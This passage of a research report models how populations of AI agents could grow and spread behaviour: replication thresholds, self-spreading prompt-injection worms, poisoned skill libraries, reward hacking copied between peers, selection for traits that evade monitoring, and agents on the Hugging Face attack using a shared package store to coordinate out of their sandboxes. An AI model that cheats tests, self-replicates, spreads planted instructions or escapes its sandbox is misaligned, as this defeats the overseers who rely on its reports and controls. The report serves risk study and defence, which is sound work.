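where *p_ref* is the success rate in a tested group of *N_ref* agents. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, and each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). In the search model, β equals ρ / ln *B*, where *B* is the number of options at each step and ρ is the rate at which failures fall with depth. In practice, researchers could estimate β directly by testing groups of several sizes.

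Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *p_crit* gives the critical population:

*N_crit* = *N_ref* × ((1 − *p_ref*) / (1 − *p_crit*))^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed in 10% of attempts, when 20% would be needed for growth. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so doubling the group lowers its failure rate by only 2.4%, from 90% to about 87.8%. The threshold is

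16 × (0.9 / 0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents.

The table shows what happens on either side of it if a success doubles the population (κ = 1) and a fifth of the agents disappear during each attempt (μ = 0.2).

| Agents | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

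The agents in the bottom row are no more skilled than those in the top row. The threshold also helps defenders. If they cut a population of 1,000 to 400, it would on average keep shrinking without further effort, whereas independent agents would keep growing at the same percentage rate as before.

### How far the threshold can move

Because β appears in the exponent as 1/β, modest changes in the inputs move the threshold a long way.

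| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.025 instead of 0.035 | about 1,780 |
| β is 0.069 | 88 |
| The tested group succeeds in 15% of attempts instead of 10% | 90 |
| Losses are 25% per attempt instead of 20% | about 2,930 |

The two alternative values of β are the lowest and highest from Crawley and Tanaka's fits to OpenAI's SEC-Bench Pro results. They fitted β separately for five settings of how long the model reasons, using three group sizes each time. For BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, their values run from 0.113 to 0.328. Applying the same formula to Zhan and colleagues' scores gives about 0.026 for the five programs together and 0.056 for pandoc. A β of 0.035 is therefore a plausible size for the benefit of cooperation on hard tasks, but none of these tasks was to add agents to a population.

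The row for individual skill matters most when a developer releases a new model. If the new agents succeed 1.5 times as often in a group of 16, the critical population falls to about a fifth of its earlier value, so a group size that used to be safe may no longer be safe.

### Testing larger groups step by step

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents in the example would see the population die out, and could wrongly conclude that 1,000 of the same agents would too. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose "population pacing", in which developers enlarge a group gradually in a controlled environment and measure its abilities at each size. They combine it with "ecological red teaming", which tests whether a population can enlarge itself, how many agents each success would support, and how quickly defenders remove them. Developers would repeat the measurements for every new generation of models.

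The threshold is hard to estimate precisely. If a group of 16 succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, its true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 5.5% to 17.4%. Even if β and *p_crit* were known exactly, the threshold could then be anywhere from about 40 to about 1,900 agents. That range is too wide for anyone to safely run a group just below the estimated threshold.

Estimating β is also expensive. In the example, a group of 128 would succeed in about 16% of attempts. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 10% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need around 450 attempts at each group size. For the larger group alone, that means starting 57,600 agents. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge the expense but argue that developers should bear it before they deploy groups of an untested size.

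### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption that useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents is optimistic. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as agents are added, while token use grows with the square of the group's size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of the four tasks, but their progress usually flattened, and communication did not prevent this.

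The size at which a group stops improving depends on the model and the task. With GPT-3.5, most of the networks in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) levelled off at about a hundred agents, whereas Zhan and colleagues' agents were still improving at 1,024. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game. With two older models, the share of code changes merged into the shared version fell steeply as the groups grew. Newer models merged most of their changes even with 80 agents, though some did so by rarely editing one another's files.

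Crawley and Tanaka work out what such bottlenecks would do to their example:

- If useful work grows as *N*^0.72 instead of *N*, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,714.
- If work gradually levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents, the threshold is about 550. But if β is also below about 0.026, no group of any size can grow.
- If work peaks at 1,500 agents and then declines, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

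The upper limit in the last case would offer little protection if a congested group could split into smaller teams, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that splitting can work well.

The assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the group's size is more doubtful. It is reasonable if the group discovers a flaw in widely used software, because every member could use it on a different computer. But if a success opens a single server with room for 20 agents, a group of 1,000 gains no more than a group of 50. Losses would still rise with the size of the group, so the population would level off. In Guan and colleagues' test network, new copies at first appeared at a roughly steady rate even as the population grew, which fits the second case better. However, that network had only 33 machines, and its agents shared a fixed set of processors.

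Joint attempts also make growth erratic, which average growth doesn't show. At the threshold of 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds. With the figures used above, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 after losses and a failure multiplies it by 0.8, so one success and four failures multiply it by 1.8 × 0.8^4, or about 0.74. A typical population therefore shrinks, and the average stays level only because a few lucky populations become very large. For a typical population to grow, more than about 27.5% of attempts must succeed, which requires about 7,800 agents. The gap between the two thresholds is much smaller if successes are frequent and each adds only a few agents.

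If the loss rate rises with size because larger populations are easier to detect, the threshold would be higher, or no population could grow at all. But the model also assumes that agents start each attempt from scratch, whereas real agents can leave notes and working tools for their successors. A population that defenders had cut from 1,000 to 400 might therefore keep much of the ability it had at 1,000 and continue to grow.

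No published measurement shows a real population of agents near such a threshold. Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a prediction made before anyone has observed a takeoff, and say it does not establish how close current systems are. To find out, researchers would have to measure *p*(*N*) for the task of acquiring computers and starting agents on them, and the rates at which agents are added and lost. The public security data that Crawley and Tanaka used cover groups of up to 16 agents, while OpenAI has already run a group more than 600 times as large.

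## How behaviour spreads between running agents

A population of agents can change its behaviour without gaining members. Suppose 200 coding agents share a folder of notes, and one of them writes that a slow test is safe to skip. Agents that read the note may skip the test and repeat the advice in their own notes. Nobody has started a new agent, so the offspring mean *m* is zero, and the share under control, *C*, may still be 100%. The relevant number is the reproduction number *R*, the average number of running agents to which one affected agent passes a behaviour.

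Behaviour sometimes spreads because an attacker plants an instruction that tells each agent to pass it on. It can also spread without anyone intending it, when agents imitate what they find in one another's work. A filter that searches for hostile instructions may catch the first kind of spread but will miss the second, because imitation involves no hostile instruction.

### Messages, documents and skills

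An instruction in a message lasts only until the harness clears the agent's context, unless the agent saves it to a file. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied this with pairs of agents that talked briefly and then lost their context. An agent counted as affected if its files afterwards contained an instruction to spread the message further. Agents that had saved the message in the file their harness loads at the start of every session affected the other agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never brought it up. The number of affected agents would grow if each had at least two meetings at the 55% rate, or at least six at the 17% rate. These messages were unusually infectious because an automated search had selected the wordings that spread best.

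Assistants that cannot message each other can still pass an instruction through documents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. Alice's assistant might read a report containing a planted instruction, save the instruction to memory and later write it into a handover document, which Bob would ask his own assistant to read. Saved instructions remained in memory with no measurable loss over 15 time steps. Most losses occurred when affected assistants wrote new documents, 69% of which reproduced the attacker's goal.

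The attacker in the main tests also ran an outside server that restored the instruction's original wording whenever an assistant sent a document there. With this server, one planted document gave 32% to 73% of assistants, depending on the model, both the goal and the means to spread it. In a separate test on another model, without the server, the figure was 21%.

Some coding agents modify themselves by writing small programs, called skills, and storing them in a library for later tasks. They often base new skills on existing ones. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a few malicious skills in such libraries. The harmful code could spread without the agents running the planted skills, because they copied it into new skills, which they stored under new names and ran. A blocklist of the planted names would therefore have missed the copies. Across six models, agents added a new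 malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, and the libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. The researchers had wrapped the code in text designed to encourage copying, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied it in 11.1% of tasks without that text.

Even after the planted skills were removed, three of the six models went on producing malicious skills from their own copies. One of them, Qwen3, did so in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

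### Habits that agents pick up from peers

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn reward hacking from each other. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

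When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code from the previous round and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheats to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when it was left out of theirs.

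Agents therefore seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because they also copied cheats marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still showed agents code that passed the test, when every honest attempt had failed.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker causal evidence than the team experiments, in which Vaid chose what each agent saw, because the agents' own behaviour largely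 determined who had a cheating neighbour in the networks. On a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for four fifths of all the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse with other versions of Claude and GPT in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open-weight models on a test system that could be tricked, then gave other agents programs written by the resulting cheating models as reference material. Given ten such programs, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a cheat of its own in 85% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 17%, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%.

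In some of these experiments the cheating continued after the original cheat had left, with each agent learning only from the one before. It lasted best on hard tasks, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose each agent reads *k* earlier programs that passed the tests, and a small share *x* of those are cheats. About *kx* of the agents then see one cheat, and a fraction *θ* of them copy it. If honest attempts pass at a rate *u*, the share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is roughly

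next *x* = *kθx* / *u*.

Cheating spreads when *kθ* is greater than *u*, where *k* is the number of references, *θ* is the chance of copying, and *u* is the share of tasks that honest agents solve. With five references and a 10% chance of copying, *kθ* is 0.5. If honest agents solve 80% of the tasks, their programs displace the cheats, whose share falls by more than a third at each step. If honest agents solve only 20%, the share of cheats grows 2.5-fold at each step.

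### AgentWorm and the effect of recovery

Epidemic models divide a population into susceptible members, who can catch an infection, and infected members, who can pass it on. Members who recover may become immune or susceptible again. In *AgentWorm* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues applied a model without immunity to an attack they had built and tested in March 2026.

The attack spread a planted instruction among OpenClaw agents on an isolated network, whereas Guan and colleagues' worm started new agents on the machines it reached. A trial succeeded if the agent wrote the instruction into its own configuration, carried out the attacker's task after a restart and passed the instruction on. Over 2,250 trials, the success rate ranged by model from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. In a further 90 trials, no agent removed the instruction during five restarts.

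If each affected agent contacts five others per cycle and 84% of contacts succeed, each agent produces 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new cases per cycle. Zhang and colleagues then assume that 5% of affected agents recover each cycle because a person resets them, and arrive at a ratio of about 32.

The two figures differ because 4.2 covers one cycle and 32 covers the whole time an agent stays affected. An agent has a 5% chance of recovering in each cycle, so it stays affected for about 20 cycles on average. The result is 32 rather than 84 (4.2 × 20) because the model uses continuous rates, which allow an agent affected early in a cycle to affect others before the cycle ends. One agent and its 4.2 new cases make 5.2 affected agents, so the growth rate per cycle is ln 5.2, or 1.65. The recovery rate is −ln 0.95, or 0.051, and dividing 1.65 by 0.051 gives 32.

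The number of affected agents stops rising when new cases equal recoveries, which happens when the susceptible share is 1 divided by the ratio.

| Model | Success rate | New cases per cycle | Ratio with 5% recovery | Affected in the long run, 5% recovery | Affected in the long run, 50% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% | 4.2 | 32 | 97% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.0 | 21 | 95% | 37% |

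Kimi-K2.5 resists most attempts to pass on the instruction, yet 95% of its agents stay affected because an agent that has been reset can pick it up again. A newly reset agent has five contacts per cycle, nearly all of them affected, so it picks up the instruction again after about one cycle and then keeps it for about 20 cycles. A more resistant model slows the early spread but makes little difference to the final share of affected agents.

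Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent an outbreak. In their own model, cleaning could prevent one, but only if operators cleared more than 67% of affected Kimi agents, or 81% of MiniMax agents, in every cycle.

The success rates are measurements, but the five contacts, the 5% recovery and the ability of any of the 40,000 agents to meet any other are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests. However, counting only trials in which the agent also ran the attacker's task understates the spread. With Kimi-K2.5, the agent passed the instruction on in 55% of trials, including some in which it had refused to run the task. Counting all of them gives 2.75 new cases per cycle instead of 2.0.

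### Why *R* falls

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured *R* by tracing who had affected whom. The researchers simulated groups of 30 people and their assistants for up to 60 time steps, with three planted documents in each group. They ran each of the four models in three groups.

| Model | *R*, agents affected by step 15 | *R*, agents affected in steps 16–30 | Share of agents eventually affected |
|---|---|---|---|
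| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

*R* fell below 1 because the agents were running out of others to affect. By step 20, the instruction had already affected 36% to 43% of the agents running the three more susceptible models, and an agent typically took ten steps to affect another. A low *R* late in an outbreak is therefore poor evidence that anyone has contained it. Part of the fall is an artefact, since agents affected later had less time to affect others before the run ended.

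Some agents spread the behaviour far more than others, which the averages don't show. Of the 318 affected agents, 53% affected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. One Kimi agent affected 19 others, and without it that model's early *R* would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1. Each model had only 19 to 30 early cases, so the differences in the first column are weak evidence that the models differ.

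The agents that spread the instruction most were those whose documents the most colleagues read. Being widely read did not make an agent more likely to pick up the instruction itself. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of the widely read ones and 92% of the others eventually did. In one run, a single document led to 22 of the 30 cases. An assistant wrote it at step 5, it directly affected 14 readers over the next 41 steps, and the instruction spread from them to eight more agents.

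### Mutation, contagion and recovery

A group of agents can also go wrong without an attacker planting an instruction. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Tencent, explains this in three parts. "Mutation" is when an agent comes up with an unsafe strategy during ordinary work, without any change to its weights. Contagion is when other agents receive the strategy and adopt it. Recovery is when an affected agent drops the strategy, or somebody isolates or resets the agent.

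Mutation can be rare for each agent and still likely for the group. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unsafe strategy, then 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one. What happens next depends on

*R* = *d* × *q*,

where *d* is the average number of agents to which an affected agent hands its work before it recovers, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts the strategy. With two handoffs and a 40% chance of adoption, *R* is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches five agents on average, just as a line of successors does when *m* is 0.8. At 60%, *R* is 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing. Making mutations rarer would reduce the number of outbreaks but not their size.

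Wu, Ying and colleagues tested whether agents would adopt another model's behaviour by giving them unfinished work in 20 scenarios. In each, a model with weakened safeguards had proposed a prohibited action but not carried it out, and the new agent was told only "Continue". The four models in the main comparison carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same action directly. An agent may refuse a harmful request but finish the same job when it appears to be already under way.

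For behaviour to spread, there must also be a path between agents, and developers may leave one open without knowing it. The default settings of one public evaluation tool let two environments meant for separate tasks exchange data, while another tool blocked the same connection.

Wu, Ying and colleagues state that they have not shown a chain of agents affecting each other. They measured whether a recipient acted, not whether it passed the strategy on, and they presented the unsafe work as the agent's own history, which probably influences an agent more than another agent's message would. Their evidence that mutation is rare is also weak, because an agent that misbehaved on 10% of normal tasks would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 of them without misbehaving.

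The theory was partly a response to the Hugging Face attack. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

Unlike a person exposed to a virus, an agent can read a self-spreading message and reject it. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions, the agents became almost completely immune. Some also persuaded the affected agent to delete the message, so recovery spread too. Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass any on.

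Written warnings do not always work so well. The strictest of three sets of rules taken from OpenClaw users reduced AgentWorm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. The planted instruction was in the same trusted file as the rule against it, and models often followed whichever was more specific. Timing also matters. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of Vaid's agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

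A message can also change meaning as it spreads. In one chain run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a message about the supremacy of AI had become, after several handoffs, a plan to keep a "protocol" running until humans supplied some goals. Agents passed on the diluted version just as readily, so a count of affected agents would have overstated the danger. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that as one form of cheating passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive.

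Using a single value of *R* means assuming that each contact adds the same risk. But according to *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), the chance that an agent adopts a belief follows an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then climbing steeply as exposure increases. Under such a rule, a belief may die out when one agent holds it but take over when a cluster does. The study also found that an established belief is harder to remove than to prevent. In Vaid's teams, by contrast, one accepted example of cheating was enough to raise GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it only a little further, to 94%.

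Instances of one model share weights, so a message that persuades one will probably persuade most of the others. This makes a population built on one model either very resistant or very exposed. Mixing models helps if some of them resist. If half of an agent's contacts were immune, the average early *R* of 1.66 in the shared-document study would fall to 0.83. Attackers can adapt to each model, though, as the researchers in that study did. They needed between 109 and 4,002 test jobs to find a working attack, and GPT-5.6 Luna took the most.

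Operators can also reset the whole population at once. In the AgentWorm model, agents recover one at a time and remain in contact with affected agents, which is why 5% recovery has so little effect. A simultaneous reset removes those affected contacts, but it has to reach every agent and every file that carries the instruction, because an assistant with a clean memory can pick up the instruction again from an old document. With the AgentWorm figures for MiniMax-M2.5, if a reset missed 1% of agents, more than half the population would be affected again about three cycles later.

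## What copies inherit and which lines survive

An agent that has picked up a habit from its peers can pass it on to the agents it creates. How common the habit becomes then depends partly on how many agents its carriers create. A population's behavior can therefore change even if no individual agent does, because some lineages grow and others die out.

### What passes from parent to successor

A successor can inherit weights, code, instructions, notes and credentials. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) also lists adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Some of these parts change much more easily than others.

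| Inherited part | How it can change between generations |
|---|---|
| Weights | A copy is exact unless someone trains the model further, merges it with another or adds an adapter |
| Code | An agent can edit its harness or write new tools, though a bad edit may produce a successor that doesn't run |
| Instructions | The parent often writes them afresh, so they can change at every step |
| Notes | They grow as the agent works, and the successor can revise them |
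| Credentials | They work or they don't, and one withdrawal can disable every agent that shares them |

An agent can pass its notes and code to its successor, so the new agent can start with what its parent learned. Cadotte reports that in the contained experiments Zhou and Freeman ran at Anthropic, successors inherited and revised their parents' working notes, and performance improved over the generations. Successors can also inherit harmful changes this way. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts these changes by whether they arise in the model, the memory or the tools.

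Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model how much faster a population adapts when its members can pass on what they learn. If each member's behaviour is fixed from the start, the population adapts only as its better-suited members multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. Adaptation is faster if members learn and their successors inherit the improvement. It is fastest if members also try several versions of themselves and keep the best, provided learning works well enough.

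### How selection changes a population of unchanging agents

Evolution by selection requires that successors resemble their parents, that agents differ in what they pass on, and that those differences affect how many successors they leave. If a lineage grows only because it happened to start on an idle server, its traits have no lasting advantage.

Suppose 99% of the agents in a population each leave one authorised successor on average and make unauthorised copies at a rate of 0.1%, or one for every thousand agents per generation. The other 1% carry a note that tells them to start helpers early. They get more work done and leave 1.2 authorised successors each, but they make unauthorised copies at a rate of 2%. Every successor inherits its parent's type. If *f* is the share of agents with the note, then after *t* generations

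*f*(*t*) / (1 − *f*(*t*)) = 1.2^*t* × *f*(0) / (1 − *f*(0)).

The table starts with 10,000 agents.

| Generation | Share with the note | Average rate of unauthorised copying | Unauthorised copies made per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12% | 12 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.21% | 22 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.63% | 87 |
| 30 | 71% | 1.4% | 485 |

Each type copies at the same rate in generation 30 as in generation 0. If the operator had capped the average rate at 0.5%, the population would have first exceeded the cap in the eighteenth generation. Part of the rise in the last column occurs because the population more than triples.

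Cadotte separates the two effects by holding the population's chances to copy at ten per generation. At the start, a tenth of the agents are a risky type that makes an unauthorised copy at 51% of its chances, and the rest do so at 1%. Over eight generations, the population makes 4.8 unauthorised copies on average if both types leave the same number of successors per agent, and 22.3 if the risky type leaves twice as many.

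The speed of such a change follows from an equation that George Price published in 1970. If successors inherit their parents' rates exactly, the average rate *u* changes in one generation by

cov(*w*, *u*) / *w̄*,

where *w* is the number of successors an agent leaves, *w̄* is its average, and the covariance measures how far *w* and *u* rise together. In the example, the average rate rises by only 0.004 percentage points in the first generation, but by 0.086 points per generation once half the agents have the note. Selection is slow while a variant is rare, which gives an operator time to notice it but also makes it hard to see.

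A rare variant can also disappear by chance. In Cadotte's smallest example, a population always has two agents and starts with one of each type. The risky type is twice as likely to be chosen as a parent, but it has only an 80% chance of taking over.

### Controls that favour the agents they miss

Removing agents also changes which lineages survive. Suppose each unauthorised copy makes four more, and monitoring removes 95% of ordinary copies before they can reproduce but only 50% of a rarer kind. An ordinary copy then leaves 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 successors on average, and a copy of the rarer kind leaves two. If there are 1,000 ordinary copies and one of the rarer kind, the expected total falls to 202, then 44, then 16. Half of those 16 are of the kind that monitoring tends to miss, and that kind grows to about a thousand by generation ten, so the early fall in the total makes the monitoring look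 more effective than it is.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), examines systems that could evolve in this way. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers warn that any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it. Bacteria and pests have evolved resistance to antibiotics and pesticides for the same reason.

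A control can be worthwhile even if it makes the average agent riskier. Cadotte considers a defence that halves the number of low-risk agents every generation but does not affect high-risk ones. Over eight generations, the average rate of unauthorised copying rises from 6% to 48%, but the expected number of unauthorised copies falls from 4.8 to 4.3 because fewer agents are left to make them.

### Lineages that grow only together

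Two lineages can each die out alone but grow when they share a system. One might supply credentials, for example, and the other computing capacity. In Cadotte's model of this, an agent leaves 0.75 successors on average without help and up to 0.75 more with it. If the other lineage has *n* agents, the offspring mean is

*m* = 0.75 + 0.75 × *n* / (256 + *n*),

which is above 1 when *n* is more than 128.

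Cadotte simulated lineages of 256 agents for 12 generations. Each lineage shrank to about 3% of its starting size on average when it ran alone. When two lineages shared a system and could help each other, both grew in all 32 runs, to almost 20 times their starting size. Without that help, lineages sharing a system shrank much as they had alone, so the help caused the growth.

The mix of agents can matter more than the total. In a deterministic version of the model, a population with 256 agents of one lineage and 64 of the other declines for a few generations and then grows without limit, but a larger population with 512 of one and 26 of the other dies out. Testing each lineage by itself would miss the danger, and so would testing them together with too few agents of either.

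### Rules that fail when they alternate

The order in which an operator applies rules can also matter. In the earlier example, each planner leaves two coders under the first rule and coders leave nothing, while the second rule reverses the roles. Either rule alone ends the population. If the operator alternates them, starting with the first, a population of planners doubles every generation, but a lone coder leaves nothing and its population ends at once.

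Real rules would rarely be so absolute, but the effect also occurs under milder ones. Cadotte replaces every "nothing" with an average of 0.1 successors of each type, and lets the agents that leave two of the other type also leave 0.1 of their own. Either rule alone now shrinks the population by about 45% per generation in the long run, while strict alternation still doubles it. Of the 256 possible eight-generation schedules, 58 produce growth if the operator keeps repeating them. If each rule must stay in force for at least two generations, the population always eventually declines.

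An operator might switch rules without seeing it as a risk, for instance when patching a defence or moving work to another platform. Suppose the existing rule shrinks a population by 10% per generation. Each of Cadotte's two milder rules looks much stricter, but alternating between them instead of using the existing rule would make the population grow.

### When developers choose the parents

Some developers already use selection deliberately. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, the system picks some agents as parents, has them modify their own code to produce new agents, and discards the new agents that do not qualify for the archive. This meets all the conditions for selection, because new agents inherit code, the code varies, and some agents become parents more often than others. But the developers wrote the rule that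 picks the parents, and the agents cannot change it.

Setting the rule does not ensure that selection produces what the developers want. According to Cadotte, the Darwin Gödel Machine has already shown that an agent can find a way to inflate its score. Lo and Zhao explain why more searching does not solve this. In their model, only one of two actions works in each generation, and the members of a lineage divide between them. If the first action works with probability *p*, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its members choose it. At any other share *f*, it loses

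*p* ln(*p* / *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*))

of its growth rate. Suppose the first action works 70% of the time, but the test that guides the search treats it as working 90% of the time. The lineage settles at 90% and loses 0.154, which means it typically grows about 14% less per generation than it could. Its test results improve all the way, and trying more variants only takes it to the wrong share sooner.

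Some other systems also let agents modify the procedure for making modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, measures how productive an agent's whole branch of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### Whether selection would work against people

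In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection and that it may favour systems whose success conflicts with human interests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. Such a trait requires no motive. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors counts as selfish because people lose some control over how those successors work. Cadotte points out that cancer has the same structure, since a cell lineage can multiply at the body's expense without intending to harm it.

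Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the breeder scenario. Müller and colleagues think even breeding is risky, because farmers bred animals for traits that left them controllable, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. A dangerous system would not need human-level intelligence either, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence at all.

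In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reject Hendrycks' argument as it stands. They argue that evolution resembles natural selection less the more it is directed by intelligent planning, and that developers can select for docility. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is a strong point about a model that runs only when a customer calls it, but it applies less well to an agent that must obtain money and avoid removal to keep running, because deception could affect how many successors that agent leaves.

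In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Statistically, an agent that passes 1,000 independent tests could still plausibly fail about once in 330 runs. Boudry replies that people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics, but concedes that selecting systems by their behaviour has risks.

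Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues mainly about how close today's systems are to evolving outside human control. They are closer on policy. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Evidence that a population is evolving

Nobody has shown that a deployed population of agents evolves on its own. Müller and colleagues cite self-copying experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues as a sign that the danger is near, but they acknowledge that such copying "is not yet a consequence of evolution". Air and colleagues had also told their agents to break in and copy themselves.

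One reason to doubt that selection will have much effect is that copies of an agent are nearly identical. If they share weights, they can differ only in their code, instructions, notes and credentials. Such differences may be enough, since the two types in the selection example differed only in a note, but they have to last from one generation to the next. A parent that rewrites its instructions for every successor may lose a useful change as easily as it made it.

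Experiments so far have also been short. Guan and colleagues' week-long runs reached about five generations on average. In that time, a variant with a 20% advantage would grow from 1% of the population to about 2.5%. Among a few dozen agents, that change would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance.

To show convincingly that an inherited difference affects how many successors agents leave, researchers would first need a record of which agent created which and what each successor inherited. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact systems keep such records for instructions, memory, tools, adapters and settings. Showing that a trait has become more common is not enough, because running agents may have copied it from one another or an operator may have updated them all at once. Researchers could help to rule out both explanations by starting agents with and without the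 trait under the same conditions and keeping the two groups apart.

Cadotte proposes an experiment to check whether selection can reward the wrong thing. Some lineages would get more chances to reproduce if they scored well on a test of scientific integrity practices, such as reporting negative results, while a comparison group would get chances regardless of score. Researchers would also measure integrity in both groups separately from the test. If the first group's test scores rose over the generations while its measured integrity fell, and its successful lineages were passing on ways to game the test, selection would be spreading the behaviour the test was meant to prevent.

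## How agents organised the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that no person had asked for. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they divided up the attack and made rules for sharing the work. Their messages and reasoning are the most detailed record so far of a large group of agents forming without a human manager.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal package store,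 and agents discovered they could leave messages there.

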